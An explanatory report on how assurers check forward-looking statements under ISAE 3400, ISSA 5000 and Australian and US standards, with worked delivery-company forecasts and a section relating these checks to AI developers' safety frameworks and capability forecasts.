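# Assuring forward-looking sustainability information and AI developers' claims about future risk

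## What it means to assure a statement about the future

Assurance is an independent check of someone else's statement, with a written report for the people who rely on the statement. Its best-known form is the audit of a company's accounts, which covers money already earned and spent. But companies also publish statements about the future, and investors, regulators and customers act on those too. For example, a parcel-delivery company might promise to reach net zero by 2030, meaning it will by then add no more greenhouse gas to the air than it removes or pays others to remove. A company that builds AI models might forecast that, for the next year, none of its models will be able to carry out AI research without human researchers. That ability worries safety specialists because it could speed up AI development beyond anyone's control.

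Nobody can verify either statement today, but an assurer can examine how each company arrived at its statement. Accountants have written detailed rules for doing this.

### Who is involved, and what they check against

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international standards that many assurers follow. Two of them apply directly to statements about the future: ISAE 3400, which covers financial forecasts and projections, and ISSA 5000, which covers sustainability information. Under the IAASB's handbook of standards (2021), every engagement has at least three parties. The responsible party, here the delivery company, answers for the matter in question. The assurer, called the "practitioner" in the standards, gathers evidence and reports. The intended users make decisions based on the company's information. The company may be one of the users but not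 the only one, and the assurer cannot be the company or a user.

However, the company may choose and hire its own assurer, as a company does for its sustainability report in the IAASB's example of an ordinary engagement. This arrangement does not protect the assurer's independence, which therefore depends on ethics rules and the assurance firm's quality controls.

The assurer also needs criteria, the benchmarks against which the company prepares its statement and the assurer checks it. For a net-zero promise, the criteria might come from the IFRS Foundation's *IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures*, a reporting standard for people deciding whether to put money into a company. The IFRS Foundation's staff paper *Climate-related targets* (2026) lists what a company must disclose about each target under that standard, including the period the target covers, the base period from which the company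 measures progress, and any interim milestones. For an emissions target, the company must also name the gases and "scopes" covered. Scope 1 covers the company's own emissions, Scope 2 covers emissions from the energy it buys, and Scope 3 covers emissions from its suppliers, customers and others in its value chain.

A company can also write its own criteria. All criteria must be suitable, whoever writes them. According to the IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* (2025), this means that they lead to information that is relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. An assurer may presume that criteria are suitable if they come from law or from a recognised body with an open process, unless something suggests otherwise. The assurer cannot presume this of criteria that a company wrote for itself, which matters a good deal for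 AI.

The assurer looks for material misstatements. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* (2025), the Malaysian edition of the IAASB's text, defines a misstatement as a difference between what the company disclosed and what it would have disclosed had it applied the criteria properly. Misstatements can result from error or fraud, can be in words or numbers, and include omissions. A misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the intended users' decisions.

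Under this definition, a statement about 2030 can contain a misstatement today. Suppose the delivery company's promise covers only its own vans, and its report omits that contractors carry half its parcels. An investor who knew this might decide differently now, regardless of how much the company later emits. Conversely, missing the target in 2030 would not by itself show that the company misstated anything in 2026.

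### Limited and reasonable assurance

No assurer can be certain of having found every material misstatement. The standards therefore define two levels of assurance, which differ in how much risk of a wrong conclusion the assurer may accept.

Reasonable assurance is the higher level. The assurer does enough work to reduce that risk to an acceptably low level and then gives a positive opinion. In the model wording of ISSA 5000, the opinion begins "In our opinion" and states that the information "is prepared, in all material respects, in accordance with" the criteria named in the report. A financial audit provides this level of assurance, which is high but not absolute.

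Limited assurance leaves more risk and takes less work than reasonable assurance. The assurer expresses the conclusion as a double negative, stating that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the company failed to prepare the information in accordance with the criteria. The assurer must still plan the work so that it is likely to raise users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential". That is a low threshold, and it leaves much to professional judgment.

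Limited and reasonable assurance differ in the work the assurer does. To check a figure for next year's parcel volumes at the limited level, an assurer might ask managers how they got it and compare it with earlier years. At the reasonable level, asking managers is ordinarily not enough, so the assurer might also read customer contracts and test the company's controls over its sales data. How far readers can rely on a conclusion that "nothing has come to our attention" depends on how thoroughly the assurer looked, so a limited assurance report has to summarise the procedures the assurer performed.

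According to the IAASB, most jurisdictions that are making sustainability assurance compulsory have begun with limited assurance and plan to move to reasonable assurance later. One report can also combine the two, for instance with reasonable assurance on last year's emissions and limited assurance on everything else. A reader who wants to know how closely the assurer examined a 2030 promise has to find out which level applied to it.

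### Forecasts, projections, targets and transition plans

Statements about the future differ in what their authors commit themselves to, and the evidence an assurer can ask for differs accordingly.

A **forecast** is based on what management expects to happen and what it expects to do. The delivery company might forecast that its vans will emit 37,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide next year, given the parcels it expects to carry and the electric vans it has on order.

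A **projection** is based at least partly on hypothetical assumptions about events that management does not necessarily expect. The IAASB describes it as a "what-if" scenario. The same company might project that emissions would fall to 4,000 tonnes in 2029 if every depot had a high-capacity grid connection by 2028. The projection could be correct even if the company thinks the connections are unlikely. ISAE 3400 defines both terms for financial information, and assurers make the same distinction for sustainability information under ISSA 5000. A document often contains both, such as a one-year forecast followed by a five-year projection.

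A **target** is an outcome that an organisation says it intends to reach by a date, such as net zero by 2030. IFRS S2 does not define the word, which led companies to ask whether a "commitment" or an "ambition" counts. The IFRS Foundation staff proposed that a company consider whether it set the goal in response to a climate risk or opportunity, whether the goal gives information about the company's performance, and whether anyone can monitor progress. In one of their examples, a consumer-goods company has a broad ambition to profit from demand for sustainable products, which does not count because there is nothing to measure. The company's net-zero commitment does count, because it has specific emissions goals by scope and period. An electricity company's goal of moving 2,500 kilometres of powerlines underground to protect them from wildfires also counts, although it has nothing to do with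 cutting emissions. The IFRS Foundation's *Summary of Transition Implementation Group on IFRS S1 and IFRS S2 meeting* (2026) records that members of the expert group that discussed the staff's paper broadly agreed.

A **transition plan** sets out how a company intends to meet its targets. The IFRS Foundation's *Disclosing information about an entity's climate-related transition* (2025) quotes the definition in IFRS S2, which covers a company's targets, actions or resources for its move towards a lower-carbon economy. A delivery company, for example, might plan to replace 3,000 diesel vans with electric ones by 2029, starting with the city depots, on a fixed annual budget. A company with such a plan has to disclose its key assumptions and what the plan depends on. For the delivery company, that would include grid connections, which the local network operator controls.

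### Why assurers report on preparation

An assurer cannot report on whether a forecast will come true, and the outcome is a poor guide to the quality of the work. Some arithmetic with the delivery company's figures shows why.

This year the company carried 100 million parcels and emitted 400 grams of carbon dioxide for each, or 40,000 tonnes. Its planning team expects 105 million parcels next year, in line with a decade of steady growth, and calculates that the new electric vans will bring the average down to 360 grams. That gives the forecast of 37,800 tonnes. A manager working alone forgets about the electric vans and keeps the average at 400 grams. He guesses that the company will carry 112.5 million parcels, so his forecast is 45,000 tonnes.

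Then a competitor goes bankrupt, and the company carries 125 million parcels at 360 grams each, emitting 45,000 tonnes. The planning team's forecast was 7,200 tonnes too low, and the careless manager's was exactly right because his two mistakes happened to cancel out. An assurer who looked at both forecasts at the start of the year should still have accepted the planning team's and rejected the manager's, because the bankruptcy was not in the evidence. Over many forecasts, one would expect careful preparation to improve accuracy, but that is an empirical question that a single outcome can't settle.

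Investors want the report before the outcome exists, when even the evidence for the assumptions is partly guesswork about the future. Under both ISAE 3400 and ISSA 5000, the assurer therefore reports on whether the company prepared the information properly from its assumptions and whether those assumptions were a reasonable basis for it, but gives no opinion on whether the company will achieve the results. A model conclusion in the IAASB's handbook is that a forecast "is properly prepared, in all material respects", on the basis of the criteria.

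An assurer applying this test would have caught the careless manager, but the test is loose. If the evidence supports parcel growth of anywhere from 2 to 8 percent, an assurer will find it hard to object to any forecast between about 36,700 and 38,900 tonnes. The true figure in this example was far outside that range. A company that wants to look green also has a motive to choose the low end, and assurers working under ISSA 5000 have to watch for this bias even where each assumption is reasonable on its own.

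### The expectation gap

Readers may not know what assurance covers. The difference between what they think it covers and what it actually covers is called the expectation gap. This gap exists for ordinary sustainability figures. The IAASB observes that investors are used to audited accounts and so may expect the same level of confidence in sustainability information, although most of the new rules require only limited assurance.

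A limited assurance report can look more thorough than a reasonable assurance report, even though the check behind it is weaker, because it has to describe the assurer's procedures in some detail, while a reasonable assurance report describes them only briefly. ISSA 5000 suggests that assurers explain this to readers. Assurers may use a symbol or badge to show that they have checked something only if a written report is readily available with it.

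The gap has a second source when a statement is about the future. The assurer gives no opinion, at either level of assurance, on whether a company will meet its target, but someone who sees the word "assured" beside "net zero by 2030" may well conclude that an independent expert thinks it will.

### The same questions for AI developers

Developers here are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of them publish a safety framework, a set of rules that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Safeguards are technical or organisational measures that reduce the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests or restricting its access to the internet. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company does not release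 a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and at a "Critical" threshold it requires safeguards during development. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Developers' statements fall into much the same types as the delivery company's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, sets targets in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes the roadmap as a public list of goals that are not hard commitments. Some of these targets are easy to check afterwards. One was to launch a set of ambitious research projects, and Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had done so.

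Other statements are harder to classify. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported for Bloomberg that in December 2025 OpenAI was planning on the assumption that new models could pose a "high" risk. This resembles the hypothetical assumption behind a projection more than a forecast, since a company can prepare for something without expecting it. By August 2026 OpenAI's models had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber ability and the company was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An assurer would then have had to work with criteria that the developer had written itself and was about to replace.

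The claims that matter most for safety are forecasts of how capabilities will grow and claims that safeguards will stay adequate. A developer might forecast, for example, that no model will be able to do AI research unaided within a year. Whether safeguards stay adequate depends partly on capabilities, because safeguards that are sufficient for today's model may fail with a more capable one. It also depends on how hard people try to get around the safeguards and whether the developer keeps them in place.

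## Financial forecasts and projections under ISAE 3400

ISAE 3400 is the international standard for checking a company's predictions about its own finances, such as next year's sales or how much cash it will have when a loan falls due. It is short, at six pages of the IAASB's handbook, compared with thirty for the next standard, which covers controls at outside service providers such as payroll firms. It is also old, having begun as an auditing standard, ISA 810. IFAC, the accountancy federation that publishes the handbook, already listed it under its present number in 2010 (IFAC, 2010).

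ISAE 3400 uses dated terms. It calls the assurer "the auditor", who normally gives a "moderate" level of assurance on a company's assumptions, although the framework in IFAC's handbook recognises only limited and reasonable assurance. A moderate conclusion takes the same negative form as a limited assurance conclusion, so it makes sense to treat the two as equivalent.

ISAE 3400 covers only financial figures. It does not apply to predictions expressed in general or narrative terms, such as management's commentary in an annual report, though many of its procedures may suit them. Assurers check emissions forecasts under ISSA 5000, which reuses ISAE 3400's tests for forecasts and projections.

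### Two kinds of assumption

Most of the rules depend on whether an assumption is hypothetical or a "best estimate", the standard's term for what management expects. A single hypothetical assumption makes a forecast a projection. The IAASB's examples of companies that may need projections are a start-up and a company considering a major change in its operations.

For forecasts and projections alike, the assurer has to gather evidence on four points:

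- The best-estimate assumptions are "not unreasonable", and any hypothetical ones fit the purpose of the document.
- The company calculated its figures properly from the assumptions.
- It presented the figures properly and disclosed every material assumption, marking each as best-estimate or hypothetical.
- It prepared them on the same basis as its past accounts, so that a forecast rise in profit is not just a change in bookkeeping.

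### When to refuse, and how far ahead to look

An assurer should refuse the work, or withdraw from it, if the assumptions are clearly unrealistic. The same applies if the assurer believes the document will be inappropriate for its intended use, even when nothing is wrong with the figures. Suppose the delivery company projects its profits on the assumption that it buys its largest rival. The projection would be suitable for helping its board decide whether to bid, but in a leaflet for small investors it could make readers think the purchase was settled. The assurer therefore has to consider at the outset who will receive the document and what they will use it for.

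Refusing an engagement protects the assurer's reputation more than it protects the public. An assurer who refuses issues no report, and ISAE 3400 does not require the assurer to announce the refusal or the reasons for it. The company can then publish its figures without assurance or look for a less strict assurer.

The assurer also considers the period that the figures cover. ISAE 3400 sets no maximum, but the period should end where management no longer has a reasonable basis for its assumptions. A company launching a new product may be able to cover only a short period, broken into weeks or months, while one whose only business is a property on a long lease could reasonably cover many years.

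Readers' needs also matter, and readers may want figures for a longer period than best estimates can cover. A bank that lends for ten years, for example, would like ten years of figures. The company can provide them by using best estimates for the first year and hypothetical assumptions for the rest, but the assurer will not have tested whether the main assumptions for those later years are likely to hold.

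### Testing the assumptions and the arithmetic

The assurer first has to know the business well enough to judge whether the company has identified all its significant assumptions. This is harder than testing the assumptions the company has listed. For instance, a sales forecast may depend on no competitor cutting its prices, and the planning team may have left that assumption out because they didn't think of it.

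The assurer then looks at who prepares the company's forecasts, what documents and statistical methods they use, and what controls apply. The IAASB includes the accuracy of the company's earlier forecasts, and the reasons they missed, as only one of several examples of what to consider. Past accuracy seems to deserve more prominence, because it is one of the few pieces of evidence about a forecaster that does not depend on guesses about the future.

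For each **best-estimate assumption**, the assurer collects evidence from inside and outside the company and compares the assumption with past results. The assurer also asks whether the company can carry out its plans. If the delivery company has never opened more than two depots in a year, a forecast that depends on opening ten needs a good explanation. The assurer should spend the most effort on assumptions where a small change would change the result a lot.

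The assurer does not need evidence for a **hypothetical assumption**, but the assumption must fit the purpose of the projection, and the assurer must have no reason to think it clearly unrealistic. The assurer must also check that the company has accounted for the assumption's consequences. For example, if a manufacturer assumes sales beyond what its factory can produce, the projection must include the cost of expanding the factory or paying subcontractors.

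The assurer checks the arithmetic by recalculating the figures and looks for contradictions, such as two planned actions that could not both happen or different interest rates on different pages. If part of the forecast period has already passed, the assurer also considers how far to check the actual results for that part. Management confirms in writing what the document is for, that the list of significant assumptions is complete, and that it accepts responsibility for the information.

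Finally, the assurer considers the company's disclosures. Readers should be able to see which assumptions are hypothetical, which material ones are highly uncertain, and how much the results would change if those turned out differently. If the company gives a range instead of a single figure, it must explain how it chose the two ends and must not have chosen them in a biased way. The document also needs a date, and management must confirm that the assumptions were appropriate on that date, even if it collected the underlying data earlier.

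### The two-part conclusion

An ordinary report under ISAE 3400 contains two conclusions of different strength. The assurer gives negative assurance on the assumptions, stating that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that they fail to provide a reasonable basis for the forecast. The assurer also gives a positive opinion that the company properly prepared the forecast from those assumptions and presented it in line with the relevant accounting rules.

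The two conclusions differ because the evidence differs. An assurer can recalculate a spreadsheet and be almost certain of the answer, but no check gives the same certainty about next year's sales. That reason is defensible, but it means the firmer conclusion covers the part of a forecast that a competent company is least likely to get wrong.

Under ISAE 3400, an assurer who has reached "an appropriate level of satisfaction" is "not precluded" from giving positive assurance on assumptions. But the standard's list of what a report should contain provides only for negative assurance on them, and both of the IAASB's model reports use the negative form. An assurer who wanted to give positive assurance would have no wording to copy and no test of how much evidence is enough, which probably discourages many from trying.

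In every report, the assurer must also warn that actual results are likely to differ from the forecast, perhaps materially, because events often do not happen as expected. If the forecast is a range, the assurer adds that the result may fall outside it. In a report on a projection, the assurer describes the projection's purpose and cautions readers against using it for anything else. In the model report, the assurer also warns that results are likely to differ even if the hypothetical events occur. These warnings are accurate, but because they appear in every report, they don't help readers judge how reliable a particular forecast is.

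If something is wrong, the assurer's options depend on the problem:

- **The company has disclosed too little**, for example about an assumption to which the results are highly sensitive. The assurer gives a qualified opinion, which accepts the information except for a stated problem, or an adverse opinion, which rejects it, or withdraws.
- **A significant assumption does not provide a reasonable basis.** The assurer gives an adverse opinion or withdraws. A qualified opinion is not available.
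- **The assurer cannot carry out a necessary check.** The assurer withdraws, or issues a disclaimer, which means declining to give an opinion and explaining why.

ISAE 3400 gives no reason for ruling out a qualified opinion on a bad assumption. Its US counterpart is AT 301, *Financial Forecasts and Projections*, from the PCAOB, the regulator that oversees the auditors of US public companies. According to AT 301, the parts of a forecast depend on one another, so readers would find it difficult to interpret an opinion that accepted everything "except for" one assumption. If a large customer never arrives, the company also needs fewer drivers and vans, so a reader can't correct the figures by crossing out one line.

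### A sales forecast with one unsupported assumption

Suppose the delivery company wants a bank loan to buy electric vans and gives the bank a sales forecast for next year. This year it carried 100 million parcels at an average price of €4.00, for sales of €400 million. The forecast has three assumptions:

1. Existing customers will send 105 million parcels, 5 percent more than this year.
2. The average price will rise by 2 percent, to €4.08.
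3. A large online retailer will become a customer and send another 15 million parcels at the same price.

Together they give 120 million parcels at €4.08 each, or €489.6 million. That is 22 percent more than this year.

The assurer recalculates the total and finds no mistake. The first assumption fits ten years of steady growth, and the company's largest customers have given it similar estimates. The second follows from the company's contracts, most of which raise prices by 2 percent each January. The only support the assurer finds for the third is the sales director's confidence. The retailer has signed nothing, and nobody is negotiating with it.

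The third assumption also matters most. If existing customers sent 2 percent more parcels instead of 5, sales would be about €12 million lower. Without the retailer, they would be €61.2 million lower, an eighth of the total. The assurer would therefore find it hard to treat the missing evidence as minor.

The simplest solution is for the company to remove the retailer from the forecast, which then falls to €428.4 million. The assurer can then issue an ordinary report, with negative assurance on the two remaining assumptions and a positive opinion on the preparation.

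If the company refuses, the assurer has to give an adverse opinion or withdraw. ISAE 3400 contains no model for an adverse report, but AT 301 does. In the PCAOB's example, a company forecasts that its sales to the US military will continue at their current level. Its contracts are about to expire, it is not negotiating new ones, and the government has already hired another supplier. An adverse report on the delivery company could follow the same pattern:

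> The forecast includes €61.2 million of sales to a retailer with which the company has no contract and is not negotiating. In our opinion, this assumption does not provide a reasonable basis for the forecast.

The company could instead call the third assumption hypothetical and present the same €489.6 million as a projection of what sales would be if the retailer signed. The assurer would then not need evidence that the retailer will sign, but would need to be satisfied that the assumption suits the document's purpose and is not clearly unrealistic. The company would also have to show that it had allowed for the consequences, such as needing more drivers. If it had, the assurer could issue an ordinary report on a figure that would have received an adverse opinion if presented as a forecast.

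This can be legitimate. The bank may want to know what the loan would look like with and without the retailer, and the report would make clear that the figure depends on the retailer signing. It becomes a problem when the figure is quoted without that explanation, for example in a headline about the company's "independently checked" sales. ISAE 3400 leaves it to the assurer to judge whether a projection is appropriate for its intended use. Australia and the United States have stricter rules about this.

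### Australia and the United States

Australian assurers work under ASAE 3450, which the AUASB, the country's assurance standard-setter, published as *Assurance Engagements involving Corporate Fundraisings and/or Prospective Financial Information* (2022). It covers forecasts that companies prepare for share offers, takeovers and other purposes. The older AT 301 applies to reports dated from June 2001 onwards. These two standards and ISAE 3400 differ most in what the assurer concludes about the assumptions behind a forecast.

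| | ISAE 3400 | ASAE 3450 (Australia) | AT 301 (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion on the assumptions | Negative; positive not ruled out | Negative only | Positive |
| Conclusion on the preparation | Positive | Negative or positive | Positive |
| Separate conclusion on the forecast as a whole | None | Negative | None |
| A significant assumption lacks a reasonable basis | Adverse opinion or withdrawal | Assurer treats it as hypothetical | Adverse opinion |
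| Projections for the general public | Assurer judges whether the use is appropriate | Not allowed | Only alongside a forecast |

The AUASB allows no more than limited assurance on assumptions because the evidence for them is speculative. Under its guidance, the assurer cannot give any assurance that the assumptions are reasonable, but may be able to give limited assurance that they provide "reasonable grounds" for the forecast. Few investors are likely to notice the difference.

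In other respects the Australian standard is more demanding than ISAE 3400. The assurer must compare the company's earlier forecasts with what happened and assess its reasons for any significant misses. The assurer must also carry out a sensitivity analysis or review the company's own.

Under ASAE 3450, an assumption with no evidence and no reasonable grounds is hypothetical, whatever the company calls it, and the assurer gives no assurance on hypothetical assumptions. If such an assumption is material, the document is a projection and cannot go into a public offer document. The delivery company could still show its bank the €489.6 million figure privately, but it could not put the figure in a prospectus with an assurer's report.

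In the United States, the assurer gives a positive opinion on the assumptions. In the PCAOB's model report, the assurer gives the opinion that "the underlying assumptions provide a reasonable basis for management's forecast". To reach that opinion, the assurer must conclude that management has identified all the factors it expects to affect the business materially. The assurer must also find that "the preponderance of information" supports each significant assumption, meaning that the information on balance favours it.

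An assurer's opinion on a projection is conditional on the hypothetical assumptions. The more of these there are, and the more they matter, the less the assurer can conclude about the whole projection by testing the rest. The PCAOB recognises that at some point the assurer may be unable to reach an opinion. Projections are for people who can question the company directly, such as a bank negotiating a loan. A company can give the general public a projection only as a supplement to a forecast.

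Neither the American nor the Australian assurer gives an opinion on whether the company will achieve the results, and the American assurer also disclaims any duty to update the report if circumstances change. The wording of their reports differs because the standard-setters responded differently to the same difficulty, which is that evidence about the future is speculative. The AUASB decided that such evidence can never justify more than limited assurance. Under AT 301, the assurer gives an opinion on how well today's evidence supports an assumption, which can be established today.

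The American approach seems better on this point because it includes a test of how much support is enough. ISAE 3400 contains no such test for a "reasonable basis", and the Australian definition of reasonable grounds, "a sufficient objective foundation", mostly restates the question. However, a positive opinion does not necessarily mean a safer forecast, because assurers in Sydney and New York could do the same work on the same figures and have to word their conclusions differently. None of the three standards offers evidence that one form of conclusion leads to more accurate forecasts, which would have to come from studies of accuracy.

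The American test also has the weakness of applying to assumptions one at a time. Suppose a forecast needs three independent assumptions to hold, and each has a 60 percent chance. Each could pass, since the information favours it, but the chance that all three hold is about 22 percent (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Real assumptions are rarely independent, and errors can cancel out, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Still, a forecast can be improbable even if every assumption in it passes. Australian assurers at least have to consider the whole forecast, because they give a separate conclusion on whether it is unreasonable, although only with limited assurance.

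### Whether a revision is planned

As of early December 2026, the IAASB has not announced a revision of ISAE 3400. Its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026), updated in March, lists projects with milestones as far ahead as 2029, and a revision of ISAE 3400 is not among them. The update added a study of assurance on other specific subjects, but only to gather information.

That study may still lead to a revision. According to the IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), the board supported further work on systems and controls, on service providers, and on reports that one assurer prepares for many users. It also supported work on "various other subject matters" under its general assurance standard, which could include forecasts, though the board does not mention them. The IAASB's (2026) agenda for its Madrid meeting on 7–10 December includes the staff's final report and a draft consultation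 paper on the board's strategy for 2028 to 2031. Either document could lead the board to plan a revision, but a new standard would then probably take several years.

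## Sustainability targets, plans and projections under ISSA 5000

An assurer who checks the delivery company's emissions forecast, its net-zero target or its plan for electric vans works under ISSA 5000. The standard covers whole sustainability reports, which may include accident rates, water use and last year's emissions as well as statements about the future. It has no chapter on forecasts or targets, so an assurer has to gather the rules on them from 212 numbered paragraphs and about 600 paragraphs of guidance.

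According to the IAASB's *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance (ISSA) 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025), requirements contain the word "shall", and an assurer must follow every one that is relevant to the engagement. Guidance paragraphs have numbers beginning with "A" and often list things that an assurer "may" do. An "L" at the end of a number means that the paragraph applies only to limited assurance, and an "R" means only to reasonable assurance. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025) uses the same numbers.

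### Which claims an assurer can accept

Before accepting an engagement, the assurer has to establish that certain preconditions hold. One is that management has a reasonable basis for its information (76(b)), which usually means a working process for producing it. Paragraphs 77 to 80 add four more:

- The subject must be identifiable, and it must be possible to measure or evaluate it consistently against the criteria (77).
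- The criteria must be suitable, and readers must have access to them (78).
- The assurer must expect to find enough evidence for a conclusion, and must give that conclusion in writing (79).
- The engagement must have a "rational purpose" (80). It must be useful to readers without misleading them, and its scope must be appropriate. If it is a limited assurance engagement, the assurer must also expect to obtain a meaningful level of assurance.

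A promise to "lead the industry in green delivery" would probably fail the requirements for subject and criteria, because two assurers could examine the same company and disagree about whether it was leading. A promise of net zero by 2030 for the company's own vans and electricity can meet them. The subject is what the company discloses today about its target, such as the gases it covers and the year from which it counts progress, so the assurer does not have to measure emissions in 2030.

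The evidence precondition rules out less than one might expect, because the assurer can allow for evidence about the future being less objective than evidence about the past (A238). The test is whether budgets, contracts, board papers and calculations exist and whether the assurer can see them. If the company has only just begun to keep such records, the IAASB suggests that it hire the assurance firm as a consultant first and seek assurance in a later year (A205). The IAASB acknowledges in the same paragraph that a firm that helped to build the company's forecasting process may no longer be independent enough to check it.

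A subject or set of criteria that is unsuitable for reasonable assurance is also unsuitable for limited assurance (A192, A201), so a company cannot avoid a failed precondition by asking for less assurance. The assurer also may not agree to change from reasonable to limited assurance partway through an engagement just because evidence is missing (87, A223).

Scope is harder to police. A company may leave part of its report out of the engagement, for instance because its process for producing that part is still immature (A214). For many companies that part will be the transition plan. The delivery company could then publish assured emissions figures for last year beside an unassured plan for 2029. Some readers would assume that the assurer had checked both, and the assurer has to consider that danger. One of the IAASB's examples of a scope that may be inappropriate includes favourable information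 but omits targets the company has missed (A216). The assurer can also usefully ask whether the company uses the information in its own decisions (A217). If the delivery company's sustainability report includes electric vans but its investment budget does not, the assurer has reason to ask why.

If a precondition fails and the company cannot fix it, the assurer must turn the work down unless the law compels acceptance. A report on work accepted under legal compulsion must not mention ISSA 5000 (81). If the assurer accepts the work and then discovers that the criteria are unsuitable, they must consider withdrawing and, if they stay, must give a qualified or adverse conclusion or a disclaimer (83).

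### Targets as a source of pressure

After accepting the work, the assurer looks for places where a material misstatement is likely. This includes finding out what sustainability targets the company has set and which measures it uses to judge its performance or set managers' pay (110(c)). If the delivery company's directors receive a bonus for cutting emissions per parcel, the assurer has reason to look more closely at every assumption that lowers that figure.

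The IAASB staff's *Basis for Conclusions* (2024) explains this concern. Companies' controls over sustainability information are often less mature than their controls over accounts, which makes fraud easier, particularly when managers are under pressure to meet publicly announced targets. The board therefore added rules on the risk that managers override controls, for example by adjusting figures at the last minute (123R, 150R). It applied them only to reasonable assurance, reasoning that they require a deeper understanding of a company's controls than limited assurance does. This reasoning is consistent, but it leaves limited assurance without these rules even though the risk is just as high.

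At both levels of assurance, the assurer must also find out how the company identifies the methods, assumptions and data behind its forward-looking information, and how it decides when they need to change (117(c)).

### Limited work beside reasonable work

The central rule on forward-looking information is paragraph 146, which has two versions. It also covers estimates, meaning figures for past activity that the company could not measure exactly, such as the fuel its contractors burned last year.

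| What the assurer examines | Limited assurance (146L) | Reasonable assurance (146R) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the company applied the criteria properly | Required | Required |
| Whether its methods are appropriate | Required | Required when testing the company's work |
| Whether changes since last year are appropriate | Required | Required when testing the company's work |
| Whether its assumptions are appropriate | Not specified | Required when testing the company's work |
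| Whether its data are appropriate | Not specified | Required when testing the company's work |
| An independent estimate or range | Optional | One of three routes |
| Events up to the date of the report | Not specified | One of three routes |

Under 146R, the assurer must use at least one of three approaches: test how the company produced its figure, develop an independent estimate or range, or use evidence from later events. Under 146L, the assurer must consider whether other procedures are necessary, and may use any of the same three approaches (A455L).

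The most important gap in the table concerns assumptions. A forecast of emissions in 2029 consists almost entirely of assumptions, yet an assurer can meet the specific requirements of 146L without testing whether any of them is appropriate. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, objected to this gap in its answers to the IAASB's *Response Template for Exposure Draft of Proposed ISSA 5000* (2023). It argued that material misstatements are likely to arise in management's choice of assumptions and data, and asked the board to add both to the rule for limited assurance, but the board included neither in the final text of 146L.

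KPMG sells assurance and might benefit from rules that require more of it, but the objection seems right because 146L will apply to most of the first compulsory engagements.

Other rules partly fill this gap. A company that applies its criteria properly must choose appropriate assumptions (A454), so an assurer checking compliance with the criteria may end up examining the assumptions indirectly. If the company changes an assumption without a new reason, or uses assumptions that contradict each other, the guidance for both levels of assurance suggests challenging management about it (A459). An assurer who finds something that suggests a material misstatement has to keep investigating until the question is settled (148L). But these rules mostly help once something looks wrong, so an assumption that was too optimistic in the first year and hasn't changed since may attract no attention.

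Under 146R, an assurer giving reasonable assurance could in principle rely on later events and skip the company's methods, which is also odd because a limited assurance engagement always includes a look at them. Relying on later events can work for a forecast that runs only a few weeks past the end of the year, but not for a 2030 target, because the assurer must still gather enough evidence to support a positive opinion and hardly any of the relevant events will have happened.

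### Three ways to test a forecast

Suppose the delivery company forecasts in its sustainability report that its vans will emit 34,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide next year. To get this figure, the company multiplied three assumed values, choosing each from the low end of what the evidence supports.

| | Range the evidence supports | Middle of the range | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | 102–108 million | 105 million | 102 million |
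| Distance driven per parcel | 1.45–1.55 km | 1.50 km | 1.45 km |
| Emissions per kilometre | 230–250 g | 240 g | 230 g |
| **Total emissions** | **34,000–41,900 tonnes** | **37,800 tonnes** | **34,000 tonnes** |

**Testing the company's work** means examining its method, its assumptions and its data. For the method, the assurer checks the arithmetic, asks whether the company's reasons for choosing the method suggest bias, and looks at any adjustments the company made to a model's output (A456R). The data must be relevant and reliable, and the company must have understood them correctly, including the terms of any contracts they come from (A458R).

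The guidance on assumptions (A457R) goes further. The assurer may ask whether the significant assumptions are consistent with each other and with those the company uses elsewhere in its business, whether management intends to take the actions it describes and is able to, and what alternatives it considered and rejected. In this example, the comparison with the rest of the business would probably expose the problem. The company's sales forecast for its bank assumes that existing customers will send 105 million parcels, because the company wants to show growth, but its emissions forecast assumes 102 million, because it wants to show restraint. These assumptions are inconsistent, even though each is defensible on its own.

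**An independent estimate or range** gives the assurer something to compare with the company's figure. The assurer might use a different model, put other assumptions into the company's model, or hire a specialist (A461R). The IAASB recommends this approach when, for example, the company's controls over forecasting are weak or the previous year's experience suggests that its forecasting process will not work well (A460R).

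A careless assurer could make this test useless by combining the lowest values in the table to get 34,000 tonnes and the highest to get about 41,900, a range that just includes the company's forecast. But 146R limits the range to amounts that the assurer has judged reasonable and has enough evidence to support. That evidence has to support the total as well as each input. Parcels, distances and emissions per kilometre are unlikely to all come in at their lowest plausible values in the same year, so a careful assurer would use a narrower range that excludes 34,000 tonnes.

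**Later events** can settle some questions before the assurer signs. If the report is due in March, the company will already have fuel records for January and February. Suppose they show that the vans emitted 244 grams per kilometre, against an assumed 230 for the year. The assurer then has a good reason to ask where the savings will come from, although the assumption could still hold because winter driving burns more fuel.

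Each route's usefulness depends on how far ahead the company is looking. All three can work for next year's emissions. For a target fifteen years away, later events can't be used as evidence, and any realistic independent range may be so wide that almost every figure falls inside it. The IAASB lets the assurer decide whether a range makes sense for forward-looking information (A462R). The main check on long-range claims is therefore to test the company's own work, especially its assumptions.

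### When every assumption is reasonable but the result is not

Paragraph 179 covers the pattern in the delivery company's forecast. In both limited and reasonable assurance, the assurer must evaluate whether management's judgments and assumptions point to possible bias, even if each is reasonable individually. If the assurer finds signs of bias, they then work out what those signs mean for the engagement, and the bias counts as fraud if management intended to mislead.

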